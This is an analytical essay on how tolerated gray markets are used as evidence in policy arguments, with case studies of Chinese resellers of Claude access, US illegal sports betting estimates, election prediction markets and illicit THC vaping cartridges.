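# Tolerated gray markets as evidence in arguments over AI restrictions

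## What a tolerated gray market is and what people argue from it

When a government bans a technology, or a company refuses to sell it in some country, some users turn to foreign or informal suppliers. People on every side of the debate over the restriction then cite this continued use as evidence.

The Chinese market for access to American AI models is a current example. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, does not offer the model in China and bans accounts that it suspects people there control. Chinese programmers buy access anyway, with little secrecy. About six tenants of one office building in Beijing's Haidian district sell access to Claude and to OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to Feldman and colleagues (2026) in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*. Such resellers advertise on the shopping site Taobao, accept yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and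 relay each request to the American company through accounts registered abroad. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, writes in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026) that the resellers' customers include professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists.

### Gray, black and lawful

A gray market is the trade or use of a restricted product through unofficial channels that are either partly legal or illegal but openly visible. A black market is entirely illegal and hidden. Writers disagree about which term fits the Haidian resellers, and their choice tends to match the policy they favor. Feldman and colleagues, who want Washington to go after the resellers, call the trade a black market. The Information's news report *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, the source of the story about the building, uses the milder term in its title.

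The term "gray" fits the facts better. Chinese law requires anyone running an AI service to register it and pass a security assessment, but according to Qian, most small resellers do neither and go unpunished. Computer chips are a clearer case of partial legality. American law bars shipping the most advanced AI chips to China without a license, but reselling a chip once it is in China breaks no Chinese law, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of the smuggling by the research group Epoch AI.

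Lawful foreign use is easy to miscount as gray-market use. In April 2026, a Chinese firm could generally rent American chips in a data center abroad without breaking the rules. On November 19, the US Commerce Department began requiring a license for advanced chips in foreign data centers that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Data centers that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain one. A count of violations could therefore jump that winter without any change in the renting firms' behavior. Companies also change their own rules. In 2025, ChinaTalk's *How to Use Banned US Models in China* recorded that Anthropic let the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms use Claude if they were based in countries it served. That September, Anthropic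 barred every entity more than half owned by companies from China.

The chip rules are export controls, which require a government license to send a product or technology to foreign countries or persons. Under the U.S. Code's *Statement of policy*, the United States is to use them only as far as necessary, and only after full consideration of the effect on the American economy. For years the Commerce Department held that letting a foreigner use software over the internet, without handing over the code, was not an export.

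It departed from that view on June 12, 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not separate foreigners from other users at short notice. The government relaxed the controls about two weeks later, and Fortune (2026) reported that global access to Fable was back. Apart from that episode, the ban on Claude in China has been mainly Anthropic's own policy.

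Anthropic could switch Fable off because it is a closed model, which users can reach only through servers run by its developer or a partner. When a developer publishes a model's open weights, its numerical parameters, anyone with enough computing power can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The Chinese company Knowledge Atlas, which makes open models under the name z.ai, quickly advertised the difference. It posted that some leading models "can suddenly become unavailable", and its shares rose by more than 30% in a day, according to a June report in Fortune (2026).

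### Who does the tolerating

A gray market is tolerated when the authorities or suppliers who could act against it know about it and mostly leave it alone. They have different reasons for doing so.

The buyer's government often bears none of the harm that the restriction is meant to prevent. Qian thinks Beijing is not "especially motivated" to cut its developers off from American models. The China scholar Matt Sheehan told WIRED that officials there have little trouble with American products as such (*How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, 2026). Policing thousands of tiny sellers would cost money and slow down Chinese programmers.

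The supplier's government wants the rule, or once did, but much of the evasion happens in third countries, where resellers set up shell companies to sign contracts and American investigators have limited reach. Priorities also change. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing rule for AI chips and model weights in January 2025. The next administration announced that May that it would drop the rule, never enforced it, and formally rescinded it only in November 2026. Washington is less relaxed about tolerance by other governments. In its November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls, said it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions.

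Companies have the most awkward motive for tolerating a gray market, since people who evade a sales ban are still paying customers. Osawa writes in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that Anthropic "quietly flourished in China" through businesses that got around its restrictions. But Anthropic also requires foreign phone numbers and bank cards, and in April 2026 it began asking some users for a photo ID and a live selfie, which is more than its rivals do. So Beijing tolerates the Haidian resellers while Anthropic opposes them.

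A party's tolerance of a gray market doesn't show that it has judged the product safe unless it has looked at the harm and would suffer from it. Beijing's indifference to Claude resellers therefore shows almost nothing about whether the trade endangers anyone in the United States.

### Four arguments from the same facts

People draw four quite different conclusions from a tolerated gray market.

- The harmlessness argument: people already use the technology through unofficial channels; little harm has come to light; so the restriction is unnecessary.
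- The danger argument: people use the technology beyond anyone's supervision; that use does real harm; so the authorities should keep the restriction or tighten it.
- The regulation argument: people use the technology and some come to harm; the harm comes from the lack of supervision; users would move to a supervised seller if they could; so the government should legalize the technology and supervise it.
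- The futility argument: the restriction exists to stop people using the technology; they use it regardless; so the restriction does not work.

The harmlessness argument depends almost entirely on its second premise. A lack of observed harm is evidence of safety only if somebody was in a position to observe it, so anyone making the argument has to know the detection rate, the share of all cases that investigators or reporters find. They also have to show that gray-market users resemble the people the restriction targets. WIRED's reporters met academics and engineers in China who preferred Claude for writing code. If a thousand such users do no damage, that is reassuring about programmers but weak evidence about a person trying to make a weapon, who may be one user in ten million and may need years.

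People who make the danger argument can usually point to a harm, but they must also trace it to the technology. Early in 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the resulting models might lack safeguards and could be used for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The copying is alleged to have happened, but the misuse is a forecast, possibly a good one, and nobody should count it as harm that has already occurred.

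Other harms in the same trade are reasonably well established, but they come from the unofficial sales channel. Qian describes stolen credit cards, customers' private data up for sale, and poor people recruited abroad to pass identity checks with their own faces. She adds that many of these harms have nothing to do with AI. Someone making the danger argument will count them as harms of the gray market and ask for a crackdown. An advocate of regulation will reply that the ban created the market in borrowed faces, and that selling Claude openly in Shanghai would end it. Settling this would require comparing the rates of harm among users of lawful and unofficial supplies, and knowing how many people would switch. Switching is a practical problem for the regulation argument, because resellers charge as little as a tenth of Anthropic's official price, which a law-abiding seller could not match.

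The first three arguments rely on the idea of marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it. A chatbot that repeats a dangerous recipe from a library book adds little risk, while one that corrects the reader's mistakes may add a great deal. A gray market complicates the comparison because it is part of what people can already do. The easier it is to buy Claude from a reseller, the less benefit or harm an official opening of the Chinese market would add.

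The futility argument is the only one that doesn't need harm data, but it depends on how much use there would have been without the rule, which nobody can observe. Its proponents often add that a comparable product is available from outside the controlling country. Export law calls this foreign availability and treats it as a reason to drop a control. To qualify under the US Bureau of Industry and Security's definition, the product must be available in fact, from a non-US source, in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective, and of comparable quality. Federal regulations (eCFR) let claimants submit evidence such as foreign makers' catalogs and production figures.

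A smuggled Nvidia chip in Shenzhen is American, and so is Claude when a Haidian reseller supplies it, so neither counts as a foreign source under the second part, however easily people can buy it. A Chinese-made chip or a Chinese model might qualify. Leakage of the controlled product and competition from another product are separate reasons for thinking a control useless, and evidence of leakage is not evidence of competition.

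### The standard reply: a leaky control can still work

Defenders of a control usually answer the futility argument by saying that few rules are meant to eliminate use. A control does part of its job even when anyone can find a seller, because it makes the product more expensive, scarcer or less reliable, and some buyers give up or buy less.

A control can reduce how many AI chips buyers get even while smuggling thrives, if smuggled chips are more expensive. A buyer with a fixed budget who pays *m* times the normal price gets 1/*m* of the normal quantity. Epoch AI notes that smuggled AI chips may resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the same money would buy between half and two-thirds as many chips. A buyer who raises their budget enough can still get the normal quantity, in which case the control only makes the chips more expensive.

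The reply depends on facts about price and volume, which do not always support it. Claude costs less from a Chinese reseller than from Anthropic. Qian concludes that blocking access rarely stops determined users and instead raises the cost of access. This can be consistent with a 90% discount if the cost includes lost privacy and quality, since resellers may record every prompt and some swap in a cheaper model without telling the customer. These losses are real but much harder to measure than price.

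The reply does not cover every case. If a restriction is meant to keep something from a few very determined people, reducing the number of casual users achieves little. Qian makes this point about terrorists, who could plausibly get round Anthropic's checks in the same way as a blocked programmer. The reply is also weaker for products that are easy to copy. Smugglers have to carry every chip across the border, whereas one leaked copy of a model's weights can be copied a million times at almost no cost. Finally, defenders can say "it would have been worse without the rule" whatever happens, so they should name a price or volume at which they would admit that the control had failed.

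### Why the counts are poor

All these arguments depend on unreliable numbers. Sellers can't hide completely because they need customers, so reporters find Chinese chip dealers by answering their advertisements, but a company that arranges its own smuggling stays hidden. Epoch AI had to guess what share of diverted chips had been discovered. It estimated 10% to 80%, with a middle value of 25% based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. For every 100 known diverted chips, that range implies a total of anywhere from 125 to 1,000.

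Users have no reason to report themselves, and a cheated customer who complained would be admitting to breaking the rules. Often customers do not know they were cheated, because there is no reliable way to prove which model answered. The supplier's own records are also misleading. In April 2026 Singapore led the world in use of Claude per person, and Qian, who herself reaches Claude from mainland China through Singapore, clearly does not think Singaporeans account for it. When a harmful request comes through a reseller, Anthropic sees the reseller's address and not the user's, so it may attribute even the harms it notices to the wrong country.

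The companies that publish figures on the gray market have a commercial interest in them. Anthropic counts the fraudulent accounts and competes with the firms it accuses of using them. Knowledge Atlas gains customers whenever American models look unreliable. Neither is necessarily wrong, but each releases the figures that suit it, and reporters who lack better figures repeat them.

Figures also come to look better supported as they are repeated. The Information attributed its count of resellers in the Haidian building, six of roughly 30 tenants, to a single occupant. IANS, an Indian news agency that got the story through a South Korean newspaper, left out the occupant and added that tens of thousands of such resellers reportedly exist across China, without saying who had counted them. Feldman and colleagues open by presenting the six-tenant count as fact. Similarly, DeepLearning.AI's *Inside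 the Gray Market for LLM Access* repeats that Claude sells in China for as little as 10% of the usual price, and credits ChinaTalk, which published Qian's study. Qian had based the study on developers' public discussions and informal conversations. A reader who came across both articles might take them for two independent estimates.

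## Offshore betting in the United States

From 1992 to 2018, federal law confined legal sports betting largely to Nevada. Americans elsewhere bet with local bookmakers and, from the mid-1990s, with foreign websites. Advocates of legalization based much of their case on the size of this illegal market and predicted that its customers would move to licensed companies. Legalization since 2018 has made it possible to test that prediction.

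The Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act (PASPA) stopped states from authorizing sports betting if they had not already done so, but it did not make placing a bet a federal crime. Four states were exempt because of older statutes, but by 2017 only Nevada and Delaware were taking bets, and Delaware offered little more than a lottery on professional football, according to Oxford Economics' *Economic Impact of Legalized Sports Betting* (2017). The American Gaming Association, the casino industry's trade group, commissioned that study. The sports leagues defended the law because they thought betting would cast suspicion on the games, and consumer groups warned of addiction, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Irish Times (2022).

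Bettors themselves faced little legal risk. In *Gambling in the United States* (1999), the National Gambling Impact Study Commission wrote that sports betting was easy, popular and "not likely to be prosecuted". Newspapers in most of the 48 states where it was illegal printed the Las Vegas point spread, the margin by which a favorite has to win for a bet on it to pay. The commission reported 53 online sports books in May 1998 and 139 a year later.

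Some offshore sites have operated openly for many years. The Wire Act and other federal laws punish people who run an illegal betting business or handle its money, but the companies are abroad. Savage (2024) notes in *Size Matters* that it is not always clear which laws the companies have broken.

In 2012 New Jersey legalized sports betting to help Atlantic City's struggling casinos, openly defying the federal law, PASPA, and the sports leagues sued. In May 2018 the Supreme Court struck down PASPA, ruling that it infringed the rights of the states. The size of the illegal market did not settle the case, because the justices were deciding a constitutional question, but it mattered a great deal in the state legislatures, which now had to decide whether to legalize sports betting.

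### How $80 billion became $150 billion

In 1985, law-enforcement officials told a presidential commission on organized crime that they could not work out exactly how much Americans bet on sports. Their best estimate was about $40 billion a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Estimate of $40 Billion Bet Illegally on Sports Stuns Reagan Commission*.

Fourteen years later the National Gambling Impact Study Commission estimated illegal bets at $80 billion to $380 billion. The top of that range is almost five times the bottom, which suggests that nobody had measured the amount. The commission's footnote leads back to a May 1999 Las Vegas Review-Journal article about what a ban on college betting might cost Nevada's bookmakers.

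Advocates then chose whichever end of the range they preferred. In 2014 Adam Silver, the commissioner of the National Basketball Association, called for legal, regulated betting and put the market at $400 billion a year (Dockterman, 2014), which looks like the top of the range rounded up. According to Zagorsky (2018), in *Illegal sports betting in U.S. is not really a $150B business*, the American Gaming Association started from the bottom of the range, $80 billion, which it called the most conservative estimate. It then scaled that figure up to 2017 by the growth of the American economy.

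The economy roughly doubled in dollar terms between 1999 and 2017, so scaling the $80 billion guess by that growth gave more than $150 billion. This is an odd method because it assumes that illegal betting grew exactly as fast as the rest of the economy for 18 years. Adjusting only for consumer prices, which rose by about half, would have given around $120 billion, though neither adjustment makes the original guess more reliable.

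The American Gaming Association (2018) then used the figure in testimony to the New York Senate in February 2018, saying that Americans bet about $150 billion a year on sports and that around 97% of it was illegal. The percentage was probably calculated from the $150 billion rather than estimated separately, since Nevada took $4.87 billion in legal bets in 2017, about 3% of that total. *A Bet Gone Bad*, a brief for repeal from the Reason Foundation, a think tank, used $155 billion and the same 97%.

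In September, Slane (2018), in *Testimony of Sara Slane*, told a House subcommittee on the association's behalf that PASPA had "enabled" an illegal market of more than $150 billion. Michelle Minton of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in *Testimony of Michelle Minton on Post-PASPA* that Americans had bet $40 billion a year before the law and around $150 billion by 1999. This dates the association's 2017 figure 18 years too early and makes it appear that PASPA nearly quadrupled illegal betting in seven years. Six months earlier, Minton (2018) had given the 1999 range correctly in *Legalizing Sports Betting in the United States*. With the right dates, the evidence that PASPA expanded the illegal market consists of a guess from 1985 and a wider guess from 1999.

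The association already had a better estimate from an online survey of Americans that the accounting firm EY conducted for it in 2015. About 28% of adults said they bet on sports, and those who did reported staking an average of $1,554 each over the previous year. Applied to the adult population, these figures give $107 billion. Oxford Economics repeated the result in its 2017 study, but the association was still giving legislators a figure of $150 billion in 2018.

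Zagorsky, an economist then at Ohio State University, used a different check, based on Britain, where people can bet legally in thousands of shops. Britons had staked about £10 billion in a year, which came to about $67 billion for the United States after adjusting for population and the exchange rate. He was right about the association's method, but his own forecast proved too low. Licensed American companies were on course to take $100 billion in bets in 2022, with some of the largest states still closed to them. The association had estimated the illegal market badly but had a fairly good sense of how much Americans would bet if they could do so legally.

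The industry also gave legislators large projections of tax revenue, which The New York Times found were often wildly inflated. Kansans placed $350 million in bets in the fall of 2022, but the state collected less than $271,000 in tax, partly because lawmakers had let companies deduct some promotional bets.

### Counting by survey

After legalization, the association replaced the old figure with estimates based on surveys. In 2022 a consulting firm, the Innovation Group, asked 5,284 adults about their gambling over the past year, and the association concluded that Americans bet $63.8 billion a year with illegal bookmakers and offshore sites, according to Vixio's *American Gaming Association Values Illegal U.S. Gambling Market At $511bn Annually* (2022). A second survey, in 2025, produced an estimate of $84 billion.

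Surveys are better than scaling up a newspaper's guess, but asking people about illegal bets misses those who think their bets are legal. In a 2020 survey for the association, more than half of those who placed most of their bets with illegal operators believed they were betting legally, as the lawyer Darren Heitner noted in Above the Law. So researchers have to ask which sites people used.

People also misremember how much they bet. The Innovation Group corrected for this with public revenue data from legal markets, according to Legal Sports Report's *Illegal Sports Betting Share Falling As Legal Market Grows* (2025). This makes sense for legal bets, because states record what the companies take in. Nobody records illegal bets, so a correction for them has to assume that people misreport them in much the same way as legal ones.

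The sample is also small. In 2025, about 12.6% of the 2,366 respondents aged 21 or over, or roughly 300 people, were likely to bet illegally. A few heavy bettors among them could change the estimated national total by billions of dollars.

Most of the fall in estimated illegal betting, from $150 billion for 2018 to $63.8 billion for 2022, could come from the change of method, which dropped a bad estimate. A reader who compares the two figures may conclude that legalization cut illegal betting by more than half in four years.

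| Year | Illegal bets per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | about $40 billion | Law-enforcement officials' best guess |
| 1999 | $80–380 billion | A federal commission citing a newspaper article |
| 2015 | $107 billion (mostly illegal) | EY's online survey |
| 2018 | about $150 billion | The 1999 low end, scaled by economic growth |
| 2022 | $63.8 billion | Survey of 5,284 adults |
| 2025 | $84 billion | Survey of 2,454 adults |

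Other researchers estimate the market from web traffic. Savage points out that visits to a betting site don't show how much people bet, and that longtime customers of illegal bookmakers may bet more than newcomers to the legal sites. Yield Sec, an analytics firm for the gambling business, claims to solve this problem by combining traffic with advertising data and estimates of what different kinds of customer spend. It concluded that online sports betting had revenue of $29.5 billion in 2023, of which legal companies had only 35%. That leaves about $19 billion for illegal sites. The association's surveys put the revenue of all illegal sports betting, including bookmakers who deal in person, at $3.8 billion in 2022 and about $5 billion in 2025.

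The association's own members don't agree with it either. In the summer of 2025 the owner of the Circa sportsbook told Missouri regulators that 75% of American sports bets were illegal, and a lobbyist for Churchill Downs, the racetrack company, put the illegal share of revenue at 74%. The association's figure for that share was 24%. *Completely Made Up Numbers* (Pempus, 2025) quotes Nigel Eccles, a former chief executive of the betting company FanDuel, as saying the industry was using "completely made up numbers". A company that wants another state to legalize betting benefits from a high estimate of the illegal market, but the association also has to show that legalization is working.

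Britain's Gambling Commission, which licenses betting companies, has the same difficulty with sites it has not licensed. In research published in 2025, it tracked visits to these sites and time spent on them, alongside surveys of gamblers. Tracking these figures over time can show whether use is rising or falling without an estimate of the money involved. Savage's objection about the size of bets still applies, and Britons who hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN) appear to be visiting from another country.

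### Did illegal betting shrink?

Legal betting by Americans grew from less than $1 billion a month in the first half of 2019 to nearly $8 billion a month in the first half of 2022. By October 2025 sports betting was legal in 38 states and Washington, DC, with Missouri about to follow, according to Fortune (2025).

Illegal betting also appears to have grown. By the association's figures, the amount bet illegally rose by about a third between 2022 and 2025. Legal betting grew faster, from about $100 billion to $172 billion a year, so the illegal share of all money bet fell from 40% to 33%. The share of adults likely to bet illegally also rose by about a third, from 9.5% to 12.6%, so the growth in illegal betting seems to have come from more people betting rather than from larger stakes.

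Amounts staked exaggerate the sums involved, because money that a bettor wins and bets again is counted twice. Losses are a closer measure of the harm. According to the same figures, bettors' combined losses to legal and illegal operators rose from about $10.6 billion in 2022 to $21 billion in 2025, and more than four-fifths of the increase went to licensed companies.

One premise of the argument for regulation is that users would move to a supervised seller if they could. Slane cited a survey in which more than 70% of people who bet with illegal bookies said they would. Many did open legal accounts, but some kept their illegal ones. In 2025, 54% of sports bettors used only legal operators, 36% used both kinds, and 10% used only illegal ones, down from 15% in 2022. Heitner quoted a New York bettor who was perfectly happy with his offshore accounts and a few local bookmakers, because they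 always paid him and never limited his bets.

Regional comparisons do not consistently support the premise that illegal betting is more common where legal betting is restricted. The South, where only three states had working mobile betting, did account for $29.5 billion of the $63.8 billion in illegal bets in 2022, according to Front Office Sports' *Americans Place $63.8B in Illegal Sports Bets Each Year* (2022). But the West had the least, at $7 billion, even though sports betting was illegal in California. By 2025, people in the Northeast, where legal betting is widespread, were the most likely to bet illegally, at 15%.

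Illegal betting might have grown even faster without legalization. Online casinos offer a crude comparison, because only six states had legalized them by 2022. Illegal online casinos' revenue rose by nearly 38% between the two surveys, according to Yardbarker, while illegal sports betting revenue rose by about 32%, from $3.8 billion to $5 billion. If illegal sports betting would otherwise have grown as fast as illegal online casinos, licensed competitors slowed its growth only slightly. This evidence is weak, because the two businesses differ in other ways and both figures are uncertain, but it is better than assuming that every legal bet replaced an illegal one.

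Oxford Economics expected legalization mainly to shift existing bets from illegal to legal companies, with some additional betting, but its own projections fit this poorly. With online betting in every state and a 10% tax, it forecast $287 billion a year in legal bets, while EY had estimated existing betting at $107 billion. Unless EY had missed most of the market, well over half of the legal bets would have to be new. Yield Sec's data also suggest that much legal betting was new. Licensed sites took about $1.1 billion in revenue from illegal ones in 2023, under 3% of the illegal sites' business. The typical minimum deposit was $10 at licensed sites and $100 offshore, which suggests that licensed sites were recruiting beginners.

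### What happened to household finances

Economists have estimated the effects of legalizing betting by using the fact that states did so at different times. In a staggered difference-in-differences design, they measure how an outcome such as credit scores changed in a state after it legalized, then subtract the change over the same period in states that had not. They attribute the difference to legalization, assuming that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

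*The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* (Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio, 2024) applied this design to the University of California Consumer Credit Panel, a collection of consumers' credit records. By the end of the study, eight states had approved only in-person betting, three only online betting, and 21 both, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The researchers left out Nevada, where betting had been legal since the 1940s.

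The 2024 draft of *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* estimated that the likelihood of bankruptcy rose by as much as 25–30% four years after online legalization, as Front Office Sports reported. The later journal version found that any form of legal betting lowered average credit scores by a negligible 0.7 points, but adding online betting in a state that already had in-person betting lowered them by about 12 points. Bankruptcy filings, debts in collection, and late payments on credit cards and car loans also rose.

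The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size. The 12-point drop in credit scores is an average over a population in which most people don't bet. If 8% of households bet, roughly the share that appears in bank records, and only bettors' scores fell, bettors would have lost an average of about 150 points on a scale that runs from 300 to 850. If 28% of adults bet, the share in EY's survey, the loss would be a more believable 43 points. Either betting is much more common than bank records show, or something else also lowered scores in the online states.

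*Gambling Away Stability* (Baker, Balthrop and colleagues, 2025) tracks betting directly through the bank and credit card transactions of 230,000 households. About 7.7% of the households ever bet. Each dollar of betting reduced a household's net financial investment by about a dollar. Constrained households, those with little financial slack, ran up credit card balances and overdrew their accounts more often. In states that legalized online betting, household bets rose by $1,100 a year and net investment fell by nearly 14%, according to Fortune. An earlier draft put the reduction in investment at roughly two dollars for each dollar bet, CommonWealth Beacon reported. The finding still counts as evidence, but a change that large between drafts makes its exact size a poor basis for policy.

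Card and bank records miss many illegal bets because neighborhood bookmakers take cash, so a bettor who switched from a bookmaker to an app would look like a new gambler. But that bettor's savings would not change, because the same money would be going to a different company. Baker and colleagues found that legal betting came out of savings and displaced neither other gambling nor consumption, so most of it was probably new rather than a replacement for illegal betting.

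*The Consequences of America's Big Bet on Sports Gambling*, in The Regulatory Review, points out that the two teams used different data but both found harm among people with low incomes or little savings, especially where betting was online. Measured harm rose after supervision began, which is a problem for the regulation argument that harm comes from a lack of supervision. It rose because an app on every phone, with free bets to get people started, is a far better way of selling gambling than a bookie or an obscure website. Few states restricted "risk-free" offers, which some other countries ban.

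Judging by what happened after the Supreme Court struck down PASPA, the law had been holding down a great deal of betting, even though anyone who really wanted to bet could find someone to take the money. This weakens its critics' argument that the law was futile because it had done little to stop people gambling.

None of this measures how much harm illegal betting did before 2018. Nobody had comparable records of bettors' losses to bookmakers or of other harm. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Danny Funt's book *Everybody Loses* opens with the abuse that bettors sent a basketball player whose three-pointer let Purdue cover a 27-point spread. Knowing whether legalization made such abuse more common would require a count from before 2018.

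### The industry's reply

The gambling companies argue that legal betting raises money for states, deters illegal betting and exposes corruption. The last claim has some merit, because licensed companies record who bet on what, which lets them and the leagues spot suspicious patterns that would stay hidden with an illegal bookmaker. When federal prosecutors announced arrests over betting on professional basketball in October 2025, FanDuel and others could present the case as evidence that the system works, while critics could present it as proof that legal betting corrupts sport. More arrests might mean that more people are cheating or only that more cheats are being caught, and neither side can tell which without knowing the detection rates before and after 2018.

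The association stresses that the illegal share of betting is falling and blames what remains on half-hearted policy. It told New York in 2018 that high taxes would force licensed companies to offer worse odds and drive customers away, and New York later taxed their revenue at 51%. The Northeast's high rate of illegal betting is at least consistent with this complaint. Heitner made a related complaint in 2020, when a survey found that illegal offshore activity had risen 3% in states with legal betting. Several of those states, including New York, did not yet allow betting by phone.

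The odds have worsened, but taxes can't be the whole reason. The association told legislators in 2018 that a sportsbook keeps about five cents of every dollar staked. In its 2025 figures, licensed companies kept about nine cents and illegal ones about six. Part of that gap pays for taxes and compliance, and part is what the companies choose to charge. So a bettor who prefers an offshore site may just be looking for better odds.

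When the New York Times disputed the industry's illegal-market figures in 2022, the association complained of "several mischaracterizations". David Briggs, co-founder of the geolocation company GeoComply, wrote that sports betting had shown how to "demolish a source of revenue" for organized criminals, according to Stutz in *Indy Gaming*. Ten days later, however, the association estimated that illegal bets still totaled $63.8 billion a year.

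The association has also changed what it concludes from the illegal market. Before 2018 it cited the market's size as a reason to legalize betting. In 2022 it asked the Justice Department to act against Bovada, BetOnline and MyBookie, and in 2025 its chief executive called for "a national crackdown". The association was now making the danger argument, having made the regulation argument seven years earlier. The two positions can be consistent, since many people want a legal market and a ban on everyone outside it, but the organization producing the main estimates wants them to justify action against its members' competitors.

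### Betting on elections

In disputes over election betting, federal judges had to decide what similar evidence proved. Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. In January 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, ordered the company to pay $1.4 million for offering such contracts without registering. Polymarket settled, moved its business offshore and blocked American users.

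Even after Polymarket blocked Americans, traders there bought and sold more than $3 billion in contracts on the winner of the 2024 presidential election. It is unknown how many of them were American, because an American who connects through a VPN appears to be abroad, just as a Claude user in Shanghai may appear to be in Singapore. The authorities suspected that many were American. In November 2024 federal agents searched the home of Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, but by July 2025 the authorities had dropped the investigation without charges.

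Kalshi, a New York company, ran a CFTC-licensed exchange and in 2023 proposed contracts on which party would control each house of Congress. Federal law lets the CFTC ban an event contract that is against the public interest and involves a listed activity, such as war, terrorism, "gaming" or anything illegal under state or federal law. The CFTC banned Kalshi's contracts on the grounds that they involved gaming and betting that many states outlaw. It also argued that they would give people a financial motive to spread false information or interfere with a vote, and would require a financial regulator to police elections. Kalshi sued the CFTC over the ban.

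In September 2024 Judge Jia Cobb of the federal district court in Washington ruled for the company. She reasoned that elections are not games and that trading on an election does not make the election itself illegal. Because the contracts involved none of the listed activities, the CFTC had no power to weigh the public interest, and she did not have to decide whether election betting was harmful.

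When the CFTC asked the appeals court to keep the contracts off the market during its appeal, the agency had to show that it or the public would probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. Both sides cited existing markets in their arguments.

The CFTC pointed to attempts to manipulate earlier election markets. In 2017 somebody published a fake poll that showed the singer Kid Rock ahead in a Michigan Senate race he had not entered, and the price of his contracts on a betting site rose. In 2012 a trader on Intrade, an Irish site, lost millions of dollars betting that Mitt Romney would win the presidency, possibly to make Romney's chances look better than they were.

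Kalshi used the harmlessness argument for small election markets, pointing to the lack of visible damage from the one the University of Iowa had run since 1988 with the CFTC's permission and from PredictIt, which had taken election bets since 2014. For offshore sites such as Polymarket, it used the regulation argument that Americans could reach those sites anyway, so blocking Kalshi would keep them away from the one exchange that checked identities and answered to a federal regulator.

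On October 2, 2024, a three-judge panel refused the CFTC's request. Judge Patricia Millett wrote that a substantiated risk to election integrity would count as irreparable harm, but that the agency had given no concrete reason to think these contracts would probably cause it. A fake poll that moves a contract's price is a problem for the people trading it, but the CFTC had not shown that such episodes had distorted an election. The court left the agency free to renew its request with better evidence.

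The judges found only that the side with the burden of proof had not shown that election betting would do harm over a period of weeks or months, not that it was safe. They called the underlying legal question debatable. Kalshi might have struggled just as badly if it had needed to prove safety. The Iowa market caps each trader at $500 and PredictIt capped them at $850 per contract, so traders there had little to gain from rigging an election. Polymarket had no such caps, but no American regulator could see who was trading. Later that October, Polymarket concluded that four accounts with tens of millions of dollars on a Trump victory belonged to a single French trader. He seems to have believed that Trump would win, but an outsider watching the prices could not have told him apart from a manipulator.

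The CFTC, by then under new leadership, dropped its appeal in May 2025, so the appeals court never ruled on the main question. Polymarket bought a small licensed exchange that summer, and in November 2025 the CFTC cleared Polymarket to return to the United States.

Federal approval moved the dispute to the states. Kalshi had begun offering sports contracts, which state regulators see as sports betting without a state license. In October 2026 Utah brought felony charges against the company and its two cofounders, according to Front Office Sports. The American Gaming Association, the gambling industry's trade group, is on the states' side. After helping to push sweepstakes casinos out of many states in 2025, it set out to do the same to prediction markets in 2026, according to Gaming Intelligence's *American Gaming Association lauds success against sweepstakes in 2025*.

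Offshore betting has continued even though a legal American version exists. Polymarket still runs an international platform alongside its American exchange. In October 2026, after a public backlash, it withdrew a market that it had offered only on the international platform.

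## Lung injuries from illicit vaping cartridges

When vaping began putting Americans in hospital in 2019, health officials could count the patients, whereas nobody had a good count of the harm that illegal bookmakers did. People argued about what had made the patients ill.

Vaping means inhaling the aerosol from a heated liquid, which usually contains nicotine or THC, the compound in cannabis that produces a high. Shops sold nicotine vapes openly. THC was illegal under federal law. Some states had licensed cannabis shops, but many users bought filled THC cartridges from friends or dealers. In August 2019 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, began receiving reports of severe lung damage in people who vaped. Most patients were under 35, and nearly half needed intensive care. The CDC named the illness "e-cigarette, or vaping, product use-associated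 lung injury", or EVALI.

The CDC stopped collecting cases from the states in February 2020. Its final count was 2,807 hospitalized patients or deaths, with 68 deaths confirmed (*Outbreak of Lung Injury Associated with the Use of E-Cigarette, or Vaping*, 2020). The count is probably good by gray-market standards, because people whose lungs are failing go to hospital regardless of what they bought or where. It leaves out milder cases, which the CDC dropped from its count in December 2019. That month Anne Schuchat, the agency's second-in-command, told reporters that the outbreak was "a new phenomenon" and not an old syndrome that doctors had been missing (*Vaping-related lung injury cases in EDs decline, fresh concerns emerge*).

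The CDC had substance-use data on 2,022 hospitalized patients. Of these, 82% reported using THC products and 57% nicotine products, with many using both. Only half of the THC users told investigators where they got the products. Among those who did, 78% had used only informal sources such as friends, dealers and online sellers, and another 6% had used both informal and commercial sources. The 78% is therefore a share of roughly 830 people, not of all 2,807 patients.

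### Finding the additive

Investigators began by testing the products that patients had used. In September 2019 a New York State laboratory reported that each of 34 patients who had used THC products had at least one that contained vitamin E acetate. Dealers used this oily form of the vitamin, common in skin creams and food supplements, to dilute THC oil. The two liquids are about equally thick, so a buyer would have trouble noticing. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested patients' THC products from around the country, it found the additive in only 49% of the samples. But many patients had used several products, so some of the samples without it may have come from cartridges that had nothing to do with the illness.

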